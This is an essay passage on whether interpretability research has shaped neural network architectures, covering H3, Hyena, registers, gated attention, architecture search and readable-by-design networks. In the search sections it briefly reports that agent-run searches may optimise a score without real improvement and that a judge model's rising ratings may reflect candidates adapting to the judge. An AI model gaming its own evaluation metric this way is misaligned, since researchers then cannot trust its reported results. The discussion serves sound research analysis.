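In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues likewise list incompleteness among the field's open problems, along with scale, generalising from one case to another, and robustness against people who try to defeat the methods. They distinguish an ambitious programme, which aims to explain completely how a model works, from a pragmatic one, which judges methods by their performance on particular safety tasks. They also count false confidence from partial or mistaken explanations among the research's own dangers, and say it is still unclear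 whether current methods are good enough to deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

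## Has looking inside networks led to better architectures?

In 2019, Olah told Byrnes that understanding a trained model might inform design choices. In InceptionV1, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature and geometry all form in one part of the network, so adding neurons there might help it recognize 3D shapes better. Olah acknowledged that his team had studied the network for a long time and come away with one suggestion, while someone else had added a lot of layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

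His best candidate for a real success at the time was earlier work on checkerboard patterns in the images that networks generate. The patterns come from a layer that enlarges an image by adding up overlapping patches, so some pixels receive more contributions than others. Olah remarked that fixing this improved benchmark scores less than it helped models do what people intend. The fault also follows from the layer's arithmetic, so understanding it doesn't require knowing what the trained weights represent.

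Researchers have since credited several other architectural changes to a better understanding of networks. They had examined quite different things before making each change.

### From induction heads to recall tests

Olsson and colleagues needed to know how induction heads work to design the smeared key, a mixture of neighbouring keys that gave one-layer models in-context learning. But they tried it to test their explanation, not to build a better language model.

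Their work had more influence on design through the tests it suggested to people who wanted to replace attention. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running memory of fixed size. At step i, it updates the memory x using the current input u, and then computes an output y:

x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i

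y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

Training sets the numbers in A, B, C and D. The computation these models need grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language than transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tried to find out what was missing. They gave small models two artificial tasks drawn from research on induction heads. In the induction task, a special marker appears twice in a random sequence, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the recall task, the model sees a list of pairs, then the first item of one pair, and has to give the second. For example, after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2.

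The existing state space models did badly on both. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

| Model | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
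| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

H3 computes three signals from each token, called Q, K and V as in attention, and combines them like this:

output = Q ⊙ diagonal(shift(K) ⊙ V)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the signals position by position. "Shift" is a state space model that remembers the last few inputs, and "diagonal" is one that can hold on to a value for the rest of the text. To see how this solves the recall task, suppose that K and Q are 1 for the token "a" and 0 for anything else, and that V is the value of a digit and 0 for a letter. Suppose also that the shift moves K along by one place, and that the diagonal part keeps a running total:

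| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K, shifted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted K × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

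The shifted K lets through only the token that follows "a", the running total stores it, and Q releases it when "a" appears again. This copy of the mechanism works only for "a", so the network needs more copies for "b", "c" and "d".

The shift does the same job as the smeared key. With suitable weights, its output is exactly the mixture that Olsson and colleagues used. But Fu and colleagues arrived at it from scores on tests they had chosen based on research on a trained circuit.

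H3 nearly matched transformers, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than a transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. The hybrid is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it looks, because Gated State Spaces, which had failed both tasks, reached 19.8 with two attention layers. With attention in both models, H3's lead shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2, so a little attention seems to supply most of what H3 adds.

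*H3* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2023) announced the release of models with up to 2.7 billion weights. A later survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), describes H3 as the first model to close most of the gap in language performance between state space layers and attention.

### A test that was too easy

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to longer sequences, larger vocabularies and extra tasks such as counting. They called these tests "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks", but they only measure whether a model gives the right answers, which doesn't require looking at its weights.

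The Hyena layer alternates two operations. A convolution gives each position a weighted sum of earlier positions, with weights that depend only on how far back those positions are. A gate then multiplies the result by a signal computed from the current token. H3 is the special case with two rounds of these operations. On recall tasks with 131,000 tokens, Hyena was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for H3.

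In ordinary language modelling, Poli and colleagues reported that Hyena matched a GPT-style transformer with about 20% less computation when both had 355 million weights. After the longest training run, Hyena's perplexity was 9.2 and the transformer's was 9.1. For their smallest models, the reduction in computation was under 1%. Hyena was about 100 times as fast as well-optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but no faster on texts of 2,000.

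The claim that Hyena matched transformers did not hold up well. Later that year, a team that included some of the researchers behind Hyena trained 17 models of various kinds on the same data (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023, *Zoology*). At about 360 million weights, Hyena's perplexity was 10.07 and the transformer's was 9.44. This transformer had a more modern design than the one Hyena had matched, which probably explains some of the difference.

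Arora and colleagues then asked which tokens the other models were getting wrong. They picked out tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier pair. In the story about Marta Quill, the "Quill" that follows the second "Marta" is such a token. To exclude phrases that a model might have memorised, they counted only pairs that occurred at most 1,250 times in training. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for an average of 82% of the gap.

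A comparison of smaller models shows how so few tokens can have such a large effect. On the recall tokens, the transformer's perplexity was 2.16 and Hyena's was 5.00. In nats, the unit of prediction error used for induction heads, these are 0.77 and 1.61, a difference of 0.84. Since recall tokens are 6.4% of the text, they raise Hyena's average error relative to the transformer's by 0.84 × 0.064, or about 0.054 nats. The total gap between the two models was about 0.052 nats, so recall explains all of it. For the larger H3 model, recall explained only about two thirds of the gap.

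Greater size did not fully make up for Hyena's weakness at recall. A transformer with 70 million weights predicted the recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

This was odd, because H3 and Hyena had passed the recall test almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues found that the test had been too easy. It used a small vocabulary and asked one question per sequence, always at the end, whereas ordinary text requires many recalls at unpredictable places. They wrote a harder version in which the model sees "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and then has to give the numbers paired with A, C, F, E and B in turn, which are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

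If each answer takes up a place in the sequence, the second A comes 10 places after the first, the second C 8 places after, and the second B 16 places after. A convolution's weights depend only on distance, and training fixes them in advance, so the network has to handle every distance that might occur. Attention can find a matching token at any distance. In experiments with sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, attention solved the task with a width of 64 numbers per token, while the gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the sequence length to get more than 90% right.

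Arora and colleagues also tested whether recall was really the cause. They started with a simple gated convolution model and added three attention layers, restricted in different ways:

| Model (about 360 million weights) | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Gated convolutions only | 11.01 |
| With attention for randomly chosen tokens | 12.94 |
| With attention only for tokens that had appeared earlier in the text | 9.54 |
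| With attention for all tokens | 8.59 |
| Transformer | 9.44 |

Attention helped when applied to the tokens that might need recall and hurt when applied to random ones, which is good evidence for the diagnosis, at least in models of this size. Three unrestricted attention layers were enough to beat the transformer.

Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) mentions weeks spent revising the recall test. Researchers had known since 2022 how induction heads recall a token, but this didn't show how demanding recall is in real text. They learned that from the mistakes of models that had passed the earlier version of the test.

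As for adoption, neither H3 nor Hyena replaced attention at the frontier, where most general-purpose models are still transformers.

### Spare tokens for images

Register tokens are a better example of a design change that came from looking inside a trained network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token. DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, worked well with LOST, a method that finds objects using a network's internal features. DINO's successor, DINOv2, was better at most things but did badly with LOST. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined DINOv2's activations to find out why.

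About 2% of the patches had activations roughly ten times as large as the rest. These outliers were mostly in plain areas of background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

Darcet and colleagues used probes to see what information the outliers contained. A probe correctly identified an ordinary patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. In a test of recognising aircraft types from a single token, accuracy was 79.1% with outliers and 17.1% with ordinary patches. The researchers inferred that the network was overwriting patches it didn't need and using them to store information about the whole image.

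Their remedy was to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. The network can use them as working space, and they are thrown away at the end. The outliers disappeared in all three kinds of model that Darcet and colleagues retrained. The effect on performance varied:

| Model | Classification, without → with registers | Marking out regions | Finding objects with LOST |
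|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

The gains are large in the task that prompted the investigation and small elsewhere. OpenCLIP got slightly worse at finding objects, even though its outliers had disappeared. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) reports that adding four registers increases computation by less than 2%.

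Darcet and colleagues credit the mechanism to Memory Transformers, a 2020 design that used extra tokens to improve translation. Studying DINOv2 gave them a reason to try it on images.

The explanation for why registers help may also be partly wrong. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) got a similar effect by adding a register to a finished model, without retraining, and letting it hold the large activations. Using more than one register made almost no difference. The paper suggests that the main role of registers may be just to hold large activations, rather than to store facts about the whole image.

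Some vision models now use registers. The official DINOv2 collection includes versions trained with registers, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses these versions in its experiments. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, has four registers in every model. The paper reports clearer attention maps, but attributes them to registers together with a change in how the network represents position.

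### A gate that came before its explanation

Language models have a similar quirk. The weights that an attention head gives to different tokens must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put that weight somewhere, often on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Gated attention removes most of this effect, though Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did not design it for that purpose. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, they compared more than 30 variants of attention with gates in different places, kept the one that worked best, and then investigated why it worked.

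The winning gate multiplies the output of each attention head by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here Y is the head's output, X is the list of activations for the current token, and W is learned in training. If XW is −3 for some part of the output, σ gives about 0.05, which nearly removes that part. A head can therefore contribute almost nothing without having to direct its attention to a token that adds little to its output.

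Some of the results for a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights were:

| Version | Perplexity | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Gates shared between heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

The best version also raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.79 to 60.82. Extra capacity does not explain the gain. One gate per head adds only 1.6 million weights, while adding 400 million weights in the form of more experts lowered perplexity only to 5.964. Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, where each step changes the weights more, a smaller model trained successfully only with gates.

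Removing the sink does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement. With shared gates, the first token still receives 30% of the attention, but the model keeps about 85% of the gain in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to two other effects of the gate. It adds a non-linear step between two linear ones, which lets a head compute more kinds of function, and most of its values are close to zero, which filters out irrelevant information.

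The sink may matter more for long texts. When Qiu and colleagues extended their models to handle 128,000 tokens, the ungated model scored 31.65 on a test of long texts and the gated one scored 58.82. They suspect the ungated model relies on its sink and can't adjust when the text gets longer, but acknowledge they have no rigorous explanation.

A 2023 paper by Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues, subtitled "Removing outliers by helping attention heads do nothing", had already linked gates to odd activations and used gates to make models easier to compress. Qiu and colleagues name it as their closest precursor. Their 2025 result came from a broad comparison of variants, though someone could have started from the earlier paper and reached better language models. Alibaba, where several of the 2025 researchers work, has since built gated attention into Qwen3-Next, a family of large released models.

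### How much came from looking inside?

Researchers built and tested six changes in these cases. Two, smeared keys and registers, came from studying the insides of trained networks. H3, Hyena and the hybrids in *Zoology* came mainly from testing what networks could do. Gated attention came from trying many variants, and most of the explanation came afterwards.

The three changes based on tests owe something to interpretability, since the idea that recall matters for language came partly from induction heads. It is hard to judge how much they owe. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to work from 1969, and others had used it to study neural networks by 2014. Someone might well have tried the same test without knowing about induction heads, but they would have had less reason to expect it to predict performance on real text.

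Registers are the clearest support for Olah's expectation that understanding trained models would teach us about design choices. A score alone would have shown that DINOv2 was bad at finding objects, but not that a few background patches were the problem. Registers also fit his remark about checkerboard patterns, because adding them did more to make the network's features usable than to raise its main benchmark scores. For language models, the change with the best evidence of a broad benefit came from the kind of trial and error that Olah had called a formidable competitor.

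We can't tell from six cases how often the approach works. We know about these cases because they led to improvements, and nobody has counted the studies of trained networks that didn't. These researchers also didn't compare their method with putting the same effort into untargeted changes. In Olah's example, that comparison had gone badly for the approach.

In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 papers on practical uses of mechanistic interpretability. Their headings include safety, bias, multilingual ability, reasoning and efficient training, but not architecture design. They attribute the rapid progress of language models mostly to larger models, more data and more computation. They think that this approach is running into bottlenecks and that a better understanding of internal mechanisms should now guide improvements, though this is more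 a hope than a finding.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

Hubinger had conceded in 2019 that interpretability would probably speed up capabilities. H3 gave people who worried about this a concrete example. Its designers had used published research on induction heads, done largely for safety, to build a language model that could handle longer texts. Some AI safety researchers argued online that such findings should not be published by default.

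The worry applies even if interpretability researchers don't want to build stronger models. In a scenario described by one commenter on Hubinger's post, theorists explain why the best current models work, and experimenters use these explanations to rule out unpromising ideas and find a better model sooner. The field then has new models that it still doesn't understand, although it understands last year's models better.

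Others replied that the record so far was reassuring, because no advance that researchers credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and hardly any had held up at larger scale. They also warned against relying on a paper's own claims about the value of its technique. Hyena, for example, was reported to match transformers, but within the year it failed to match a stronger one.

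This reply also weakens the case for studying networks to make AI safer, because it relies on the research having produced few results. One participant pointed out that interpretability had done just as little for alignment, and that more papers used it to improve capabilities than to improve alignment.

Later examples have weakened the reassuring reply only a little. Registers came from studying a trained network and were widely adopted, but the adoption was among vision models and the gains were mostly modest. Gated attention reached large language models, but its adoption didn't depend on interpretability. Withholding the work on induction heads might have delayed H3, although the recall test was already public and H3 had little effect on frontier models.

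Some people who found the record reassuring still did not conclude that researchers should publish everything. So few of these advances last that each failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, and one advance that worked at scale could matter more than all the others combined.

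## Can such knowledge direct an automated search over architectures?

People designed H3 and registers one change at a time. An automated search can test thousands of candidates without anyone understanding them, which is why Olah treated search and understanding as rivals in his wager. Understanding can also help a search, because people decide which architectures it covers, how it picks the next one and how it scores the result. Knowledge of trained networks could improve any of these decisions.

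### Where knowledge could enter

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes a typical search space. The search designs a small building block for a language model, and people fix the rest of the network. The block has eight nodes, each of which applies one of four simple functions to either the block's input or the output of an earlier node. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, so there are 8! × 4⁸ possible blocks, or about 2.6 billion. The search can't find anything outside those blocks. Someone who knew from trained models that recall matters in language could expand the search space with components that are good at recall, such as attention.

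The simplest search strategy picks candidates at random. An evolutionary strategy changes parts of good candidates, and other strategies train a second network to propose candidates. If a diagnosis showed that a candidate failed mostly at recall, the search could try changes meant to improve recall.

The first architecture searches estimated each candidate's performance by training it in full, which takes a lot of compute. Later searches used a proxy, a measurement that takes less compute and stands in for the property people care about. For example, a search might stop training early or have all candidates share one set of weights. Knowledge of trained models might provide better proxies, such as a quick test of whether a candidate can form a mechanism that large models need.

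### How much one experiment can tell

Olah told Byrnes that learning whether the loss went up or down after an experiment gives a researcher one or two bits of information at best, while understanding the resulting model could give orders of magnitude more. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

With perfectly chosen questions, 32 bits would be enough to single out one of the 2.6 billion blocks. But an experiment provides less than one bit if most changes fail, because a failure is then no surprise. If a change helps with probability p, finding out whether it helped provides this many bits on average:

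−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

That is 0.47 bits if one change in ten helps, and 0.08 bits if one in a hundred does.

Researchers can get more information than this without looking inside a network. The loss shows how much a model improved as well as whether it did, and Arora and colleagues found that recall was the problem by sorting a model's errors by token type. A person who spent one working day studying each of 25,000 candidates would need about a century, so software would have to do most of the inspection. Extra information also helps only if someone can work out what to change in response, which Olah had difficulty doing with InceptionV1.

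### When random choice does as well

Around 2019, several studies asked whether elaborate search strategies were better than picking at random. Earlier comparisons had not given random search much of a chance. One had tried a single random architecture and another had tried eight. With about the same computation as a leading method called DARTS, Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300, stopping the training of weak candidates early. They tested the results on a standard language task:

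| Method | How it picks candidates | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline | 8 at random | 59.4 |
| ENAS | a second network proposes them | 56.3 as published, 58.6 in a later retraining |
| Random search with early stopping | more than 300 at random | 56.4 |
| DARTS | gradual adjustment of a blend of options | 55.7 as published, 55.9 when repeated |
| Random search with shared weights | 2,000 at random in each trial | 55.5, then 56.5 when repeated |
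| A hand-designed network | people | 54.4 |

Two runs of the same random method differed by a full point, more than the gap between most of the methods. Early stopping was also an unreliable way to compare architectures. The best architecture from the second run was slightly ahead of the one from DARTS after 300 passes through the data, but clearly behind after 3,600.

Random search tests many candidates and keeps the best, but *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) found that even a single architecture drawn at random did almost as well as those the search strategies found. It attributed most of the recent gains in accuracy to better training procedures that people had designed. People had put so much knowledge into the search spaces that few bad choices remained.

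This doesn't hold for every space. In a standard collection of image networks, *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) found that random search reached an average accuracy of 93.66% even after training 2,000 networks, while the best network in the collection had 94.18%. The difference is small, but it left room for a better strategy to improve on random search. In less restricted spaces, random choice can fail completely. These studies mainly suggest that knowledge is most useful for defining the space, and that a clever search strategy adds little once the space is good.

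### What Primer found

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched a much more open space. Its candidates were short programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention wasn't one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. Of the random programs as long as a transformer, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. *Primer* therefore started with copies of the transformer and modified them through evolutionary search.

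The researchers wanted the architecture with the lowest perplexity after 24 hours of training on one chip. They used seven hours of training as a proxy and stopped weak candidates earlier, which cut the average to about 1.1 hours per candidate. They tried about 25,000 candidates, then retrained the best 100 in full.

Most of the winner's advantage came from two changes. One was to square the output of the ReLU function in the neuron layers. The other was to add a small convolution after the steps that compute the queries, keys and values used in attention. For the keys, the convolution computes:

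k′_j = a·k_j + b·k_(j−1) + c·k_(j−2)

Training sets a, b and c, with separate values for each number in the key. If c is 0, a is s and b is 1 − s, this is the smeared key that Olsson and colleagues tested a year later. Their work suggests that the convolution might help by making induction heads easier to form. So and colleagues also found that wider convolutions didn't help and sometimes hurt, as one might expect if the preceding token matters most. But the match between the formulas doesn't show that Primer's gain comes from induction heads, and it doesn't explain the squared ReLU.

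At 537 million weights, Primer used 4.2 times less computation to match an established transformer, and about half the computation to match a strengthened one. So and colleagues warned that these ratios grow when the baseline trains for longer, and that their models were far smaller than the largest of the time.

The winning program also contained changes that did nothing useful, such as multiplying some values by −1.12. Another change, sharing weights between queries and keys, generally made models worse. The search did not identify which changes mattered, so people removed them one at a time to find out. Primer supports Olah's respect for automated search as a competitor, because the search found a useful component before anyone had published the explanation. People supplied some of the understanding afterwards.

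### Tests that take minutes

Knowledge of trained models has had its clearest influence on performance estimation. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) ranks candidates by how well tiny versions do on six artificial tasks, a method it calls mechanistic architecture design. Three of the tasks test recall: the many-question version from *Zoology*, one where the items to match are several tokens long, and one with irrelevant tokens mixed in. In the other three, the model must copy selected tokens in order, memorise fixed pairs from training, or compress a whole sequence into one token so that a layer of neurons can reconstruct it. Poli and colleagues based the compression task on interpretability research suggesting that early layers gather information spread over several tokens into one.

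The researchers tested 21 architectures, using two-block versions that train on a task in minutes. To check whether the scores predict performance at larger scale, they trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Better scores on the small tasks correlated with lower perplexity in the large models, and the best hybrids had up to 20% lower perplexity than leading designs for the same computation. In one family of hybrids, the best mixture used attention in a quarter of the layers that combine information across tokens.

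The relationship was strongest among variants of one architecture, such as successive improvements to Hyena. It was noisier across different kinds of architecture, which an open search has to compare. The ranking also changed with the data. When the models read text as single bytes instead of larger tokens, transformers did worse than all the alternatives.

Here, people chose both the tests and the 21 candidates. The tests measure only a model's outputs, so knowledge of its internals affects the result only through the choice of tasks. An automated search could use the same scores, and Poli and colleagues suggest that the scores could lead to faster, automated design.

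### Searches run by language models

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to propose architectures, write the code and interpret the results. This changes the search space to include any architecture the language model can program. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model only designs a starting architecture and the space around it, and a conventional algorithm does the searching.

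The best-known early system is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used to look for cheaper alternatives to standard attention. It ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights. Of these candidates, 1,350 beat the baseline, an existing design called DeltaNet. The researchers tested about 150 of them at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The table shows how many points these gained over DeltaNet on the benchmarks used in the search and on six new ones, with a design by people, Mamba2, for comparison:

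| Architecture | Benchmarks used in the search | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best discovered architecture | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| Average of the five | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 |

The best architecture lost most of its advantage on the new benchmarks, as one would expect if the search had partly fitted the old ones. But Mamba2, which this search hadn't selected, lost its advantage too, so the new benchmarks may just be less sensitive to differences between good models. Either way, "state of the art" overstates the results. About three quarters of the candidates beat the baseline, and one of the five finalists scored slightly below DeltaNet on the benchmarks used in the search.

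Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, ran a newer search with 16 agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each received a profile from a different scientific field. They evaluated 63 candidates at 150 million weights, and the best one beat the baseline clearly at retrieving facts planted in a text:

| Retrieval test | Baseline | Discovered architecture | Gain in points |
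|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy used in the search, 150 million weights | 28.9 | 50.0 | 21.1 |
| Full test, 150 million weights | 25.8 | 29.8 | 4.0 |
| Full test, 1.3 billion weights | 66.9 | 67.3 | 0.4 |

Part of the drop comes from a change in scoring. The proxy checked the answer with the correct preceding tokens supplied, whereas in the full test the model had to write the answer itself. The architecture kept other advantages at the larger size, including a gain of 1.9 points on common-sense questions, so it may well be an improvement. But someone who saw only the proxy results would have expected a breakthrough in retrieval.

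The choice of objective also mattered. When Liu and colleagues ran a search that rewarded only text prediction, the winning architecture did better on one of two language tests but worse on the other, and worse on common sense and retrieval.

This search provides some evidence for Olah's view of feedback. One change improved language modelling but weakened retrieval and common sense. An agent used that pattern to work out that the network was updating its two memories in the wrong order, and reversing the order produced the winning design. When the researchers erased each agent's private notes between experiments, the best overall score fell from 1.04 to 0.56, although the agents could still see everyone's results. The researchers ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

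By contrast, in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single agent keep a change if the score improved and discard it otherwise, a rule that reduced each experiment to one bit. The agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks. One early idea accounted for about 80% of its gain on a standard image test, and the agent then spent dozens of experiments on small changes that achieved little. Safdar and Saadeldin blame the rule for most of this caution. Progress resumed after they gave the agent access to research papers, though they changed other things at the same time.

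Critics also question whether these systems search architectures at all. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a popular project in which a language model repeatedly edits a training program and tests each version for five minutes. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) uses this project as a test case and lists learning rate, width and depth among the settings the language model adjusts. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents that only tune numbers in a fixed architecture would offer little beyond older software.

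In ASI-Arch, more than half of the ideas came from published human research, according to a language model that classified them. The agents in these searches get feedback as scores, training curves and written notes. In Byrnes's terms, they are acquiring knowledge of design choices. They could also use interpretability tools to examine the candidates' weights, which would test Olah's argument more directly.

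### What a proxy is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a search depends on its proxy. Suppose the proxy score and the true quality both follow a normal distribution, and r is the correlation between them. A candidate whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average is then, on average, r·z standard deviations above average in true quality. The best of 100 random proxy scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the expected gain is about 2.5r. For other numbers of candidates, the gains are:

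| Correlation r | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 2.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.26 | 3.47 |

Picking the best of ten candidates with a good proxy gives a better result than picking the best of 10,000 with a poor one. This is the strongest argument for using interpretability in performance estimation, since a better proxy can help more than a huge increase in computation. The table also shows why the selected candidates perform worse than their proxy scores suggest. At r = 0.3, the best of 100 looks 2.5 standard deviations better than average but is only 0.75 better.

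Proxies may also be less reliable among the candidates a search prefers. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared how architectures ranked after short and longer training. The rank correlation was 0.90 for 20 random architectures and 0.73 for 20 proposed by a trained search strategy. The difference could be due to chance because the samples are small, but correlations usually fall when all the candidates are similarly good.

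The calculation assumes that large errors are very rare. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme ones are much more common than in a normal distribution, selection can stop working. Suppose a proxy is exactly right for 98% of candidates. For the other 2%, it adds an error that is unrelated to true quality and is at least 100 standard deviations, exceeding 1,000 in a tenth of these cases and 10,000 in a hundredth. If any candidate has such an error, the search will choose one that does, and its true quality will be average.

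| Candidates | Chance that none has an error | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.26 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | almost zero | almost zero |

Searching harder makes the result worse, and retesting the finalists may not help. Among 25,000 candidates, about 500 would have these errors, so every candidate in a retest of the top 100 would have them.

Errors like this happen in architecture search. If a faulty design lets a language model see the tokens it is supposed to predict, the model can get an extremely low loss without being any good. ASI-Arch stops runs with suspiciously low losses and, at a later stage, checks that changing a token doesn't affect the network's activations for the tokens before it. These checks work because people know about the fault and can describe it exactly.

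### Selecting for safety

None of the searches described here selected for a safety property. Researchers have searched for image classifiers that resist adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes, and have then attacked the winners to test their resistance. This is safety in a broad sense, but there appears to be no published search that selected language model architectures for honesty, the absence of hidden goals or readability, and then checked that property in a larger model.

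An automated search is limited because small candidates lack some of the properties that matter. A network with 20 million weights can't plan to deceive anyone, so a search at that scale can't select against it. Such behaviour may also depend on later stages of training that the search leaves out. Readability is a more realistic target, because even a small network has neurons and circuits to examine, and the design of attention can affect where circuits form. A search could describe each candidate's neurons automatically, as Tigges and colleagues did, and measure how well the descriptions predict when the neurons fire on new text.

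The result would then have to hold at scale. Trott's previous-token heads appeared at about the same point in training in models of different sizes, which is encouraging. But the outliers that led to registers appeared only in the three largest of six DINOv2 models, so a search over the smaller ones would have had nothing to select against. To estimate r for readability, researchers would have to train many architectures at both sizes and measure readability in each, much as Poli and colleagues did for perplexity. Twenty-one architectures would be too few to estimate a weak correlation precisely, since a measured value of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.65. Estimating r for honesty would be even harder, because there is no agreed measure of honesty in the large model to compare with.

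A readability score may also become largely uninformative once a search optimises it. Suppose the score is the share of neurons with accurate descriptions. A network with 1,000 neurons could score 95% if 950 of them did trivial jobs, such as detecting commas, while the other 50 and the attention layers did the important computation. The search would select for any architecture that produced this result, even if no one intended it.

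ASI-Arch had a similar difficulty with a different score. A third of each candidate's score came from a language model that judged qualities such as elegance and novelty. The scoring was designed so that measured improvements counted for less and less late in the search. Meanwhile, the judge's ratings kept rising. Xu and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the search was being steered towards more principled designs, but the ratings would also rise if the search were adapting to the judge's preferences.

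Architecture search optimizes a score less strongly than training optimizes a network against a signal from its own activations. Choosing one of 25,000 candidates conveys at most about 15 bits of information, whereas training can adjust every weight to satisfy the signal. That advantage shrinks when language models propose the candidates, because an agent that knows how the score works can deliberately design for it. Liu and colleagues list this among their ethical concerns and note that agents may improve a metric without improving broader capabilities.

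One precaution is to judge the finalists by a test that was not used in the search. Olah's auditing game would be a good test of readability. Researchers could tamper with large versions of the winning architecture and an ordinary one, then see whether auditors find the changes more often in the winner.

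## Can a network be built so that what it learns is readable?

Developers can also aim directly for readability by choosing operations or training rules that give a network parts people can understand. Researchers have tried making neurons compete, holding almost all the weights at zero, and adding a layer of named concepts. Barez and colleagues survey several such methods, which they call interpretability by design, and treat readability as a matter of degree. None of the methods they survey makes a model's computation completely understandable.

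### Making neurons compete

An ordinary neuron's activation depends only on its own total input. In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried a function called *softmax linear units*, or SoLU, which makes it depend on the other neurons in the layer too. If uᵢ is the total input to neuron i, its activation is

uᵢ × e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + …)

The fraction is neuron i's share, and the shares of all the neurons in the layer add up to 1. A neuron with a large input takes most of the total and leaves little for the others. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and the network could store a feature in one of them or spread it across four:

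| Input | Activation of each neuron in use | Length of the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to one neuron, 0 to the rest | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 2 to each of four neurons, 0 to the rest | 0.44 | 0.88 |

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared values. Both inputs have length 4, but the output is four times as long when the feature has its own neuron, which creates an incentive during training to represent the feature that way.

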